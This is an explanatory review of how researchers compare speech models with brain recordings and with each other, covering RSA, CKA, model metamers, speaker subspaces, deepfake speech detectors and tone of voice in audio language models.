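Suppose Anna and Ben each say "You're coming tomorrow" twice, once happily and once sadly. The four recordings make six pairs. The speaker table has a 1 for each pair with different speakers, and the emotion table has a 1 for each pair with different emotions. The last column gives a hypothetical model's distances, which are 0.8 times the speaker difference plus 0.2 times the emotion difference.

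| Pair | Speaker | Emotion | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna happy, Anna sad | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Anna happy, Ben happy | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Anna happy, Ben sad | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Anna sad, Ben happy | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Anna sad, Ben sad | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ben happy, Ben sad | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The speaker and emotion tables correlate at −0.5, even though each speaker produced each emotion equally often. This happens because no recording is paired with itself, so two recordings by the same speaker always differ in emotion.

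The model's distances have a correlation of 0.97 with the speaker table and −0.28 with the emotion table, but the model may still encode emotion. A network with two units could produce exactly these distances, measured as squared straight-line distances. One unit's activity would differ by 0.89 between the speakers, and the other's by 0.45 between the emotions. The squares of these differences are about 0.8 and 0.2, and the distance is their sum when both speaker and emotion change. A probe could read the emotion perfectly from the second unit.

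A strong dimension can therefore hide a weak one. In this example, regressing the model's distances on both tables at once solves the problem by recovering the weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With real speech, the researcher would add tables for pitch, loudness and anything else that might differ between recordings. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026), which tested speech language models, used tables for ten acoustic properties, including variation in pitch and small irregularities in vocal fold vibration.

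A matched-content contrast is simpler still. The researcher compares only happy and sad recordings of the same person saying the same words, which removes the large differences between speakers. The model's distance for these pairs is 0.2, but it would be 0 if the model ignored emotion. In practice, two happy recordings by Anna would also differ a little, so each speaker should record each emotion several times. If the model represents emotion, the distances between happy and sad recordings should exceed those within each emotion.

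Trapeau, Thoret and Belin (2023), in *The Temporal Voice Areas are not "just" Speech Areas*, encountered the same problem in brain recordings. They studied regions of auditory cortex that respond strongly to voices, using fMRI recordings of five people who heard 48 sounds. At first, the regions' distances closely matched a table that separated speech from everything else, including other vocal sounds. But speech also activated these regions more strongly overall. After the researchers removed differences in overall strength, the best match was a table that grouped all human voices together. (Other researchers have used RSA to study how the brain distinguishes individual voices.)

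A system can make heavy use of the difference between two sounds even when the distance between their representations is small. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both mattered equally to its task, but in the last layer before the output the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that this imbalance can make RSA misleading. By that measure, two networks that performed the same hard computation were less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features.

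### Centered kernel alignment

AI researchers more often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Let *X* be a matrix of one system's activity, with a row for each sound and a column for each unit, and let *Y* be the same for the other system. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

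CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Apart from a constant, *Y*ᵀ*X* contains the covariance of every unit in one system with every unit in the other. The numerator adds up the squares of these covariances, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

CKA can also be calculated from tables with one row and one column per sound. These tables contain similarities (*XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ) where RSA uses distances, and CKA centres them so that every row and column adds up to zero. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that of these two differences, only the centring matters. RSA gives exactly the same score as linear CKA if it uses squared straight-line distances, centres its tables and compares them by cosine similarity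 (their overlap, scaled to a maximum of 1).

The choice makes a large difference in the four-recording example. The speaker and emotion tables have a cosine similarity of 0.5 without centring, an ordinary correlation of −0.5, and a CKA of 0. Zero is the most sensible value because speaker and emotion vary independently in these recordings. The model's CKA is 0.97 with the speaker table and 0.24 with the emotion table.

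Strong dimensions still dominate the CKA score. A second model that encoded only the speaker would have a CKA of 0.97 with the first, despite having no information about emotion. Centring can also hide a difference. If sadness shifts a model's activity by the same amount for every sentence, CKA between the happy recordings and their sad counterparts is 1, although a probe could separate the two sets perfectly.

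An encoding model can reweight the units in the same two-unit network, whereas RSA and CKA keep the network's own scaling. If an electrode responded only to emotion, the regression would put all its weight on the emotion unit and predict the electrode perfectly. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compared regression with RSA on simulated responses. It found that regression was better at identifying the right model when the responses were weighted sums of features, while RSA based on correlation distances was better when the responses depended nonlinearly on how similar the stimuli were.

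The amount of data also affects CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that ordinary CKA can give inflated scores when there are few samples, and describes an unbiased version that removes the inflation. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) showed in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that recording from too few neurons makes CKA too low.

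### Matching layers to brain responses

In *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks for speech recognition*, Wingfield, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used RSA to compare the layers of a speech recogniser with the brain. They trained the recogniser on 200 hours of BBC television. It had five hidden layers of 1,000 units each, followed by a layer of 26 units that forced it to compress its representation of the sound.

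Sixteen people listened to 400 separate words, all spoken by one woman, while sensors on and around their heads recorded electrical and magnetic activity. The team estimated where in auditory cortex the activity came from. For each small patch of cortex, they built a table of the distance between the two words in each of the 79,800 possible pairs. They built the same kind of table for each layer of the network and compared it with the cortical tables, repeating the comparison with delays of up to 250 milliseconds between the sound and the brain's response.

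In the left hemisphere, the network's input matched the back of the superior temporal cortex best at delays of 0 to 70 milliseconds. Most hidden layers matched an area further forward, where the match was most widespread at about 170 milliseconds. The fourth hidden layer had no significant match there, but the fifth and the narrow layer did. The results suggest an early and a late stage, without an orderly progression through the layers. The team mainly reported how much of the cortex showed a significant match, not how strong the match was.

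They then moved the narrow layer to the position of the layer that had failed to match, and the network recognised words substantially better. The brain recordings led them to a useful design, but the improvement doesn't prove that the new network worked more like a brain. Engineers elsewhere had reached similar designs without brain recordings. The experiment also can't show whether the network and the brain treat speakers or tones of voice alike, because one woman spoke all the words, each in isolation.

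In *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* (2026), Luo, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of HuBERT that takes in both sound and video. Twenty people heard 16 one-minute speeches mixed with equally loud noise from roads or playgrounds, while watching a video that either matched the noise or didn't. The team recorded the listeners' EEG and compared it with the model before and after training the model to transcribe speech in such noise.

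When the video matched the noise, every layer of the model showed a significant similarity to the EEG recordings. When the video didn't match, only the first layer of the original model showed a significant similarity, and no layer of the retrained model did. Luo and colleagues point out that they had retrained the model only on matching videos, but that can't explain why the original model showed the same contrast. The 16 speeches give only 120 pairs per table, so the results may depend on which clips the team used.

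The researchers separated sound from language by fitting an encoding model to the EEG and using it to simulate the brain's response to one feature at a time: the loudness of the speech, the loudness of the noise, the start of each word, or how unexpected each word was. Simulated responses to loudness resembled the shallower layers more, and those to word features resembled the deeper ones more. Word features became the better match at about layer 8 in the original model and at layer 6 after retraining. Retraining also moved the peak match for noise loudness from layer 6 to layer 4.

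Each simulated response is only the feature itself, blurred over time by weights fitted to the EEG. A layer that follows the loudness of speech will therefore resemble the simulated response to loudness whether or not it processes speech as the brain does. This means the result mostly describes which features each layer carries. The change after retraining still suggests that the model learned to process noise in earlier layers.

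### Audio language models and EEG

*Do Models Hear Like Us?* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far between audio language models and the brain. It covers 12 open models and two sets of EEG recordings. In one set, 49 people listened to the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which the researchers divided into 84 sentences. In the other, 19 people heard 736 sentences.

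Each row of their tables was a moment within a sentence, whereas the earlier studies had one row per word or per speech. The comparison therefore tested whether two moments that produced similar activity in a model also produced similar activity in the brain. The team used eight measures of similarity and reported the best layer for each. The table shows two measures for four of the models, on the *Alice* recordings.

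| Model | RSA (Spearman) | Rank out of 12 | Linear CKA | Rank out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.203 | 1 | 0.201 | 9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.185 | 4 | 0.179 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Omni | 0.177 | 6 | 0.278 | 2 |
| Ultravox (8B) | 0.138 | 12 | 0.281 | 1 |

Ultravox ranked last by one measure and first by the other. The same happened with the second set of recordings, so this is unlikely to be chance. Similarity measures can agree more closely than this. In a vision study, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), the results from RSA and an unbiased form of CKA correlated at 0.91 across brain regions.

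Part of the disagreement among the audio models may come from differences in the amount of data. Yang and colleagues resampled the EEG to match the number of time steps each model uses per second. Models with fewer steps per second therefore have fewer moments to compare, which tends to inflate ordinary CKA. Yang and colleagues seem to have used the ordinary version, because their CKA scores are identical to those for another of their eight measures, the RV coefficient. Kornblith and colleagues had noted that linear CKA and the RV coefficient are the same, so the study has only seven distinct measures.

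All the scores were significantly above chance, but the test was lenient. The researchers shuffled the moments, as in *Mapping Whisper Representations*, which destroys gradual change over time along with any real match. A stricter test would compare a model's table for one sentence with the EEG for another sentence of the same length. This would keep the gradual change and show how much of the match depends on the sentence itself.

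Among four quarter-second windows, RSA scores were highest between 250 and 500 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues connect this to the N400, a brain response that is larger when a word doesn't fit its context. The timing is compatible with that, but they didn't compare expected with unexpected words, so the match may be unrelated to meaning.

Their result on prosody also depends on the measure. For sentences with "negative" prosody, RSA was lower and CKA higher than for other sentences. The team suggests that negative emotion strengthens the broad relationship between the model and the brain but disturbs its finer structure. However, they labelled the sentences using a formula based on pitch and two other acoustic measures, in which low pitch counted most towards a negative label. No listener judged whether a sentence sounded negative, and the groups contained different words. The result may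 therefore reflect low pitch or another difference between the groups, such as length.

They also devised a score that combines the similarities between the sound, the EEG and the model, meant to be high only when all three agree. It averages the three squared correlations, so one strong correlation can score higher than three moderate ones. Correlations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.28, while three correlations of 0.5 give 0.25. The separate correlations are more useful, and in every group of sentences they were higher between the models' activity and the acoustics than between the models' activity and the EEG.

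### Sounds that are the same only to the model

Similarity scores compare two systems on the sounds in the experiment, which are nearly always natural ones. Model metamers test a model on sounds that nobody would record. A metamer is a physically different stimulus that produces the same response. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

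1. Play a natural recording to a network and save the activity of one layer.
2. Start from random noise and compute how the layer's activity differs from the saved activity.
3. Adjust the noise slightly to reduce the difference, leaving the network unchanged.
4. Repeat until the activity is nearly identical.
5. Check that the network also gives the same answer for both sounds.

In a network that passes activity only forwards, two sounds that match at one layer also match at every later layer. By the matched layer, the network has discarded any remaining differences between them. If people discard the same differences when recognising words, they should hear the same word in the metamer as in the original.

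The team made metamers from two networks trained to recognise words, each with a simulated cochlea at the input. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and identified the word in the middle of each clip by choosing from a list of 793. They recognised the words in metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell sharply for later layers. Metamers from the last layers sounded like noise, even though the networks classified them as the original words.

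Other networks mostly failed to recognise these sounds too. Each network had evidently learned to ignore some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. The metamers became easier to recognise when the team trained networks on sounds with small changes designed to cause mistakes, especially when they applied the changes to the simulated cochlea's output. But metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than natural speech in every network they tested.

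In the network's RSA table, the distance between a recording of a clear word and its metamer is close to zero. The two are far apart in a table based on what people hear, because the metamer sounds to them like a burst of noise. An experiment that uses only natural speech never includes such a pair, so the two tables can agree well despite this difference.

Feather and colleagues tested this by comparing 17 auditory networks. How well people recognised a network's metamers was unrelated to how well the network predicted fMRI responses across auditory cortex (a correlation of −0.06). In speech-selective areas the correlation was 0.58, but not significant after correction for multiple tests. Using RSA instead of regression led to similar conclusions. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that a network ignores the same differences as a listener.

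The metamer test has limits. A network that copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the originals. Failing the test shows that a network's features aren't enough to explain how people recognise words, but the brain may still have those features. People might also have blind spots, and researchers can't look for these in the same way because they can't measure all of a listener's brain activity. Feather and colleagues think such blind spots are unlikely to explain the results, since changes to training and design removed many of the networks' peculiarities.

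Most follow-up work has studied other kinds of model. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of single image networks are unrecognisable, but found that images matched to several networks at once can look natural, which supports the view that much of the problem comes from the quirks of individual networks. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extended the method to networks that process graphs.

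For speech, *Signatures of the Auditory Cortex Reveal Discrepancies Across Speech Recognition Models* ran simulated versions of fMRI experiments on the models. Models trained to recognise units smaller than words, such as single speech sounds, best reproduced the known response patterns of auditory cortex. Self-supervised models, the family that includes HuBERT, did worse. In the 2023 study by Li and colleagues, HuBERT predicted electrode recordings best of five networks, so the ranking of speech models also depends on the test.

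No one appears to have published metamers of Whisper, HuBERT or an audio language model. They would be especially useful for studying prosody. A researcher could record "You're coming tomorrow" as a question, make a metamer from each layer of Whisper's encoder, and ask listeners what the words are and whether they hear a question or a statement. If listeners could make out the words in a layer's metamer but not tell that it was a question, that layer would have lost the intonation. This might be harmless in a model that only transcribes, but in an audio language model, later stages could no longer use intonation to distinguish the question from the statement.

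## How do speech models represent who is speaking?

Listeners hear one voice whether a person is asking a question, whispering or laughing. To recognise a speaker, they have to attribute these different sounds to the same person, and the same words spoken by someone else to a different person. Psychologists call these two tasks "telling together" and "telling apart". A speech model that tracks speakers has to do both.

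### Voices in the brain

The temporal voice areas are regions of higher auditory cortex that respond more strongly to voices, with or without speech, than to other sounds. Humans have three on each side of the brain (posterior, middle and anterior), and macaques have similar areas. To see how single neurons in these areas represent voice identity, Giamundo, Trapeau and colleagues (2025, *Voice identity invariance by anterior temporal lobe neurons*) recorded from the anterior voice area of two macaques. The animals heard 25 "coo" calls, five from each of five unfamiliar macaques.

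Of the 217 neurons that responded to the calls, 114 (53%) responded consistently to one caller's calls. For each neuron, the team took the caller that evoked the strongest response and checked whether that caller's five calls stood out more clearly than any of 99 random sets of five calls. Choosing the best of five callers makes a neuron more likely to pass the test by chance, but chance should still account for only about 5% of neurons.

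A classifier using all the neurons' responses identified the caller 88% of the time a tenth of a second after the call began (chance was 20%). But it was trained and tested on repeats of the same 25 calls, so it could have learned each call individually. The distances between responses are better evidence. Responses to different calls by the same animal became more alike within 20 milliseconds, while responses to different animals moved only slightly further apart, so the neurons mainly grouped each animal's calls together. This held after the team controlled for each call's average spectrum, but that control doesn't account for how the pitch changes during a call. The study used only five callers and one type of call, so it can't show whether a neuron's response to an animal would carry over to another type of call, such as a scream.

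Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of personally familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, scanned 26 people as they heard natural speech in three voices: one belonging to somebody they knew well, one they had learned in the laboratory, and one that was almost new. The familiar voice produced the least uniform brain responses, although the team had expected it to produce the most uniform. Responses to different clips of the familiar voice differed more from each other than responses to different clips of the other two did, and they also differed more from the responses to other speakers. Yet listeners recognised the familiar voice best, at 98.9%, compared with 87.6% for the trained voice and 85.4% for the new one.

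Kanber and colleagues suggest that the brain stores how a familiar voice varies as well as an average pattern. Listeners may also pick up more about a friend's mood or intentions, which differ from clip to clip. Either way, a system can recognise a voice well without responding identically to everything that voice says. A search for a single "Anna unit" in a speech model could therefore fail even if the model represents Anna's voice in detail.

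### Finding a speaker subspace

A more promising approach is to look for directions in a layer's activity. The researcher averages the activity over everything each person says, which gives one list of numbers per speaker. Everybody uses much the same speech sounds, so their effects largely average out. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the speakers' averages are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The first few directions form a speaker subspace.

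Researchers can remove a speaker direction *v* of length one from the activity *z* by subtracting (*z* · *v*)*v*, as in other interventions. Suppose a layer has two units, and Anna and Ben each say "m" and "o". Anna's activity averages (3, 4) over the two sounds and Ben's averages (−3, −4), so PCA on these averages gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

| Speaker and sound | Activity *z* | *z* · *v* | After removing *v* |
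|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, "m" | (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) |
| Anna, "o" | (−1, 7) | 5 | (−4, 3) |
| Ben, "m" | (1, −7) | −5 | (4, −3) |
| Ben, "o" | (−7, −1) | −5 | (−4, 3) |

Both units originally mixed information about speaker and sound. Afterwards, the two speakers are indistinguishable, but the two sounds are as far apart as before, because the direction that separates the speakers is at right angles to the one that separates the sounds.

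Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, proposed that networks represent who is speaking and what they say along nearly perpendicular directions, since the two vary independently. They studied three networks that learn by predicting the next moments of speech. In the largest, the overlap between a leading speaker direction and the closest phonetic direction averaged 0.13, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. They then removed the speaker directions and trained probes on single 10-millisecond steps of network activity, using speech from 40 speakers.

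| Error in the largest network | Before | Directions from the same 40 speakers removed | Directions from 251 other speakers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the speaker | 0.45% | 82.3% | 65.5% |
| Naming the speech sound | 25.2% | 25.4% | not reported |
| Matching speech sounds across speakers | 4.1% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Almost all phonetic information remained, and matching sounds across speakers became slightly easier. The probe could still identify speakers far more often than the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40. It was right about a third of the time when the directions were learned from other people. A classifier that combined evidence over a whole sentence would probably do better. The method also targets only differences between averages, so it may miss a person's rhythm or how their pitch changes.

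### Changing a voice one dimension at a time

Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) later examined what the individual directions represent in *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*. They averaged the sixth-layer features of WavLM Large over each utterance, applied PCA, and compared the resulting dimensions with voice measurements from 100 carefully checked recordings of ten people.

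The leading dimension varied with average pitch and the speaker's gender. It also had the strongest link with two aspects of voice quality: jitter, which is irregularity in the timing of successive vocal-fold cycles, and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the regular vibration with that of breath and other noise. The second dimension varied with loudness and speaking rate, the fourth with the second formant, and the fourteenth with shimmer, which is irregularity in the strength of successive cycles.

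To test these dimensions, the team added a multiple of one dimension's direction to WavLM's activity at every time step, then used a vocoder, a separate network, to turn the result back into sound. Moving along the first dimension raised the average pitch from about 100 to 300 Hz and changed loudness by only 5 decibels. Moving along the second raised loudness from about 40 to 70 decibels.

Jitter, shimmer, the harmonics-to-noise ratio and the first formant did not change systematically, even though each correlated with some dimension. Those dimensions may correlate with voice quality without encoding it, or the vocoder may ignore that part of the activity and add its own voice quality. The experiment shows which information the vocoder uses, but WavLM's later layers, or a language model attached to them, might use different information.

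A sequel by the same team, *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026), separated content from speaker before looking for dimensions. It describes the activity for speaker *k* as

*X<sub>k</sub>* ≈ *C S<sub>k</sub>*

Each row of *C* describes one moment of speech with 64 numbers, and the matrix *S<sub>k</sub>* converts these into the 1,024 numbers the layer would produce if speaker *k* were talking. For example, multiplying the content of "You're coming tomorrow" by Anna's or Ben's matrix gives the layer's numbers for that person saying the sentence. Because people in the training recordings say different things, the method first pairs each moment from one reference speaker with the most similar moment from every other speaker.

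Gender correlated with no content dimension but strongly with the first speaker dimension, as did average pitch. Loudness, which rises and falls within a sentence, was mainly in the content part. Pitch also had a content dimension, the twelfth, which Janse van Rensburg and colleagues take to carry its movement within an utterance. Changing the best dimension of each part gave these ranges:

| | Speaker part | Content part | Both together |
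|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | 100–250 Hz | 100–300 Hz | 70–340 Hz |
| Loudness | 50–65 dB | 20–85 dB | 2–85 dB |

Large shifts in the speaker part changed the apparent gender of the voice. Shifts in the content part raised or lowered the pitch without changing the apparent gender, and sounded like a change in speaking style. The separation is incomplete, though. Shifting the content dimension by the same amount at every moment changed the average pitch, which is supposed to belong to the speaker. Shifting the speaker part did not change the formants, which depend partly on the length of a person's vocal tract.

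### From brain scan to voice

If a network's voice space resembles the brain's, it should be possible to reconstruct a voice from a brain scan. Lamothe, Thoret and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reconstructing voice identity from noninvasive auditory cortex recordings*. The first half of their network compresses the spectrogram of a quarter-second of speech from 8,421 numbers to 128, and the second half rebuilds the spectrogram from those. They trained it on 182,000 clips of 405 speakers in eight languages. Clips this short contain hardly any whole words, which keeps the emphasis on the voice. As a baseline, they trained a linear version of the same size on the same clips.

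Probes on the network's 128 numbers predicted a speaker's gender with 98.6% accuracy and their age group with 67.3%. They identified the speaker from 119 candidates with 38.4% accuracy, compared with 0.84% by chance. The linear version did about as well, with 40.5% for identity. Gender was again prominent, this time on the second principal component.

Three women listened to new clips during fMRI. Two heard about 12,000 each, and the third heard about 5,000. Lamothe and colleagues then compared the network with the scans in three ways.

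The encoding model predicted each voxel's average response to a speaker from that speaker's average position in the voice space. Its predictions were better than chance in primary auditory cortex and in the middle and anterior voice areas, but not in the posterior one. The linear version matched the network in the middle voice area and beat it everywhere else. Much of the information that these scans and the network share may therefore be simple acoustics.

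The network did better than the linear version in representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compared the distances between speakers in each model with those in four brain regions, in both hemispheres of three participants. Of the 24 comparisons for each model, five were significant for the network and one for the linear version. However, four of the five came from the woman who had heard the fewest clips. Lamothe and colleagues conclude that the network accounts for the voice areas better than for primary auditory cortex, but their test found no significant difference between regions (*p* = 0.30).

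The third comparison, decoding, reversed the direction of prediction. A regression estimated the 128 numbers from the brain's response to a clip, and the second half of the network turned them into sound. The researchers tested this on 18 clips, six per woman, which they had repeated up to 60 times in the scanner to reduce noise. The posterior voice area gave the best results for identity.

| Reconstructions from the posterior voice area | Guessing | Linear version | Network |
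|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier names the speaker (17 candidates) | 5.9% | 9.5% | 16.2% |
| Classifier judges gender | 50% | 72.1% | 63.9% |
| Classifier judges age group | 50% | 54.6% | 65.0% |
| Listeners judge whether two clips share a speaker | 50% | 54.4% | 63.3% |

The listeners judged whether two short clips came from the same person, rather than identifying the speaker, and were right a little under two thirds of the time. Real clips of this length are also hard to judge. The team excluded three of the twelve listeners for scoring below the 64% cut-off on the original recordings.

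The classifier's 16.2% accuracy is about three correct clips out of 18, compared with one by guessing. Lamothe and colleagues calculated significance over 40 runs of the classifier (20 random starts for each hemisphere). Those runs all used the same 18 clips, so the small *p*-values are weak evidence that the method would work for other voices. The network's reconstructions also sounded more natural than the linear ones, but its second half was trained only on voices and would tend to produce something voice-like from almost any input. The study does show that fMRI responses in the voice areas contain some information about the speaker, and that a network's voice space can help recover a rough version of it.

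### Telling real voices from synthetic ones

Software that can control the features of a voice can also imitate a particular person. Many detectors of synthetic speech use encoders such as WavLM, so it matters which information in the encoder distinguishes synthetic speech from real speech.

Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, trained a linear probe on each layer of the smaller WavLM to separate real from generated speech. They report the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of real recordings rejected. This rate generally fell with depth, to a low of 6.07% at layer 11. Combining five layers from the seventh upwards gave 6.1%, better than the 8.08% from combining all thirteen but no better than layer 11 alone.

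The team then measured how closely each layer's activity followed 17 acoustic features. For most of them, including pitch, the match peaked around layer 7 and then declined. For voice quality, the match score instead rose between the first and last layers, from 0.52 to 0.89 for jitter, from 0.53 to 0.90 for shimmer and from 0.55 to 0.94 for the harmonics-to-noise ratio. Mallat and colleagues suggest that late layers detect fakes well because their activity follows these small irregularities, which speech synthesisers often get wrong.

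This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation across layers. The match with voice quality was highest at layer 12, but detection was slightly better at layer 11. A direct test would remove the part of the activity that correlates with jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, and check whether the probe's error rises. The late layers also had errors above 30% for three synthesis systems, higher than in the middle layers.

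Deepfake speech detectors with similar error rates can rely on different features of the audio. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) compared three detectors that use WavLM and have equal error rates between 4% and 5.3%. They used gradients to find the moments that most affected each detector's score, and three researchers listened to those moments in 100 recordings and labelled what they heard. AASIST seemed to rely on silence and background noise, CA-MHFA on individual speech sounds, and SLS on word endings and gaps in the spectrum.

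Staněk and colleagues checked these labels by masking the cues. When they made the pauses in every recording resemble pauses in real speech, AASIST accepted 99.99% of fakes at its usual threshold, while CA-MHFA accepted only 5.5%. AASIST could still tell real recordings from fake ones, though, because the masking had shifted the scores of both. Its equal error rate, which allows the threshold to move, rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%. Smoothing over the loudest speech sounds raised AASIST's equal error rate much more, to 17.8%, but did not hurt CA-MHFA's performance, which is the opposite of what the labels predict. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST treats the smoothing itself as a sign of fakery.

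The encoder also influences which frequencies matter to a deepfake detector. In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) muted one frequency band at a time in recordings of speech mixed with background sounds. Muting the band below 800 Hz raised the error on fake speech from 21% to 33% for a detector built on XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, and from 23% to 27% for one built on Whisper's encoder. The errors of two detectors built on Qwen2-Audio changed by only about two points. All four detectors had errors below 10% on fake speech from sources in their training data, but 37% to 50% on a podcast-style speech generator missing from that data, where guessing would give 50%.

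### An audit of two detectors

Findings about one detector may therefore not hold for another. *Watching the wrong thing* (Lee, 2026) tested this by addressing the same nine questions about two detectors. One was a version of AASIST with about 298,000 parameters and fixed filters at its input. The other, SSL-AASIST, has similar final stages but takes its input from XLS-R, for a total of 318 million parameters.

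| Outcome | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both | 3 | Moving activity along one direction changes the verdict |
| Same answer only in some conditions | 1 | How easily an attacker can make real speech look fake |
| Opposite answers | 3 | Which branch of the network carries the verdict; why the detector fails on new recordings |
| Question has no meaning in one of them | 2 | Which frequencies carry the evidence |

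The question about frequencies lost its meaning because AASIST has units tied to frequency bands, while SSL-AASIST receives only abstract features.

The detectors failed on new recordings for different reasons. Both wrongly rejected more than half of the real speech in an unfamiliar collection. SSL-AASIST's scores still ranked real speech above fake, so moving the threshold cut its error from 28.7% to 4.2%. Moving AASIST's threshold cut its error only from 37.4% to 28.9%, because the network had already lost some of the information needed to distinguish real speech from fake. The error rate alone would not have been enough to tell which detector needed retraining.

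A probe can be accurate even when moving a model's activity along the probe's weights has little effect on the model's output. Lee tested this in AASIST, a detector of fake speech. A probe trained on the activity at one point in the model was at least 98.8% accurate, but moving the activity for a real recording along the probe's weights left the detector's estimated probability that the recording was real at 0.997, about the same as moving it in a random direction. When Lee instead added the difference between the average activity for fake and for real speech, the probability dropped from 0.997 to 0.015.

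A probe can miss the direction that matters because it is trained to classify as accurately as possible, so it gives less weight to directions with a lot of irrelevant variation, even if the network relies on them. Probes don't always fail completely, since in other tests the probe's direction worked but needed about twice as large a push. Speaker subspaces avoid this problem because PCA on speakers' averages uses the differences between averages directly. With only two speakers, the leading direction is exactly the difference between their averages.

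Lee warns against treating three out of nine as a general rate. The comparison covered only two detectors. SSL-AASIST had also trained on artificially distorted recordings, so the encoder may not explain every difference between them. Still, the two detectors share their final stages and labelled training data, which should have made them more likely to agree.

### When a model knows who is calling

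A person's voice can reveal information they may not want to share. Evidence from voice spaces suggests that both risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4o, speaker identification and ungrounded inference, are real. Lamothe and colleagues could decode gender almost perfectly from a network trained only to reconstruct spectrograms. Their predictions of age group were wrong about a third of the time, so a model that acted on such predictions would often treat people as older or younger than they are.

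Removing the speaker subspace before the activity reaches a language model would reduce these risks, but Liu and colleagues' results show that a lot of speaker information can remain, especially for new speakers. Shifting the voice along a few dimensions may not hide who is speaking either, a question Janse van Rensburg and colleagues leave open.

A researcher could test whether an audio language model uses apparent gender by recording a caller asking for advice about a loan or a chest pain, then raising the pitch in two ways. Shifting the speaker part of the activity changes both the pitch and the caller's apparent gender, while shifting the content part changes the pitch but not apparent gender. Neither shift changes the words. If the two shifts raised the pitch equally but only the first changed the advice, pitch alone could not explain the difference, and the model would probably be responding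 to the caller's apparent gender.

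## What happens to tone of voice inside an audio language model?

An audio language model can answer a frightened caller differently from a calm one who uses the same words only if information about tone of voice passes through the encoder, the projector and the language model. That information could be lost along the way, or it could reach the language model without affecting the answer.

### One sentence in seven styles

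Koduru and colleagues tracked speaking style along this whole path in three audio language models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma, which can also clone voices. As in their test of Whisper, they used recordings of people saying the same sentences in seven styles (confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered), and tested whether probes could identify the style of a speaker they had not been trained on. They also asked each model to describe the speaker's tone in its own words, and sorted the descriptions into categories by keyword.

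| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, best encoder layer | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Probe, projector | 79% | 81% | No separate projector |
| Probe, last layer | 79% | 74% | 60% |
| Model's own answers | 19.7% | 53.7% | 22.6% |

In Qwen2-Audio, information about style lasted to the final layer, where a probe identified the style correctly four times as often as the model's answers did. Random guessing among the seven styles would be right 14.3% of the time.

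The scoring exaggerates this gap somewhat. The probes were trained on the seven labels, whereas the models described the speech in their own words. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes described sad speech as "sleepy", which is reasonable but was counted as wrong. The keyword list has no category for enunciated speech, so "neutral" presumably counted as correct for both the enunciated and the default style. If so, a model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 28.6%, more than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma did.

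Whispering is a clearer case, because the prompt offered "whispering" as a possible description. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 93.9% of whispers and Qwen2-Audio only 1.2%. Qwen2.5-Omni also recognised 85.1% of laughing recordings, but only 30.4% of sad ones and 3.8% of confused ones.

Koduru and colleagues also compared the styles using centered kernel alignment (CKA). In Whisper, CKA between any two styles stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 in every encoder layer, while a probe's accuracy rose to about 83% over the same layers. The high CKA values therefore don't show that Whisper discards speaking style. Large differences between sentences dominate CKA, so it can miss a small, consistent difference between styles that a probe can detect.

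The two measures also diverged at Qwen2-Audio's projector, where CKA between styles fell from about 0.95 to 0.60 but probe accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. The projector changed which differences were large without removing the information the probe used.

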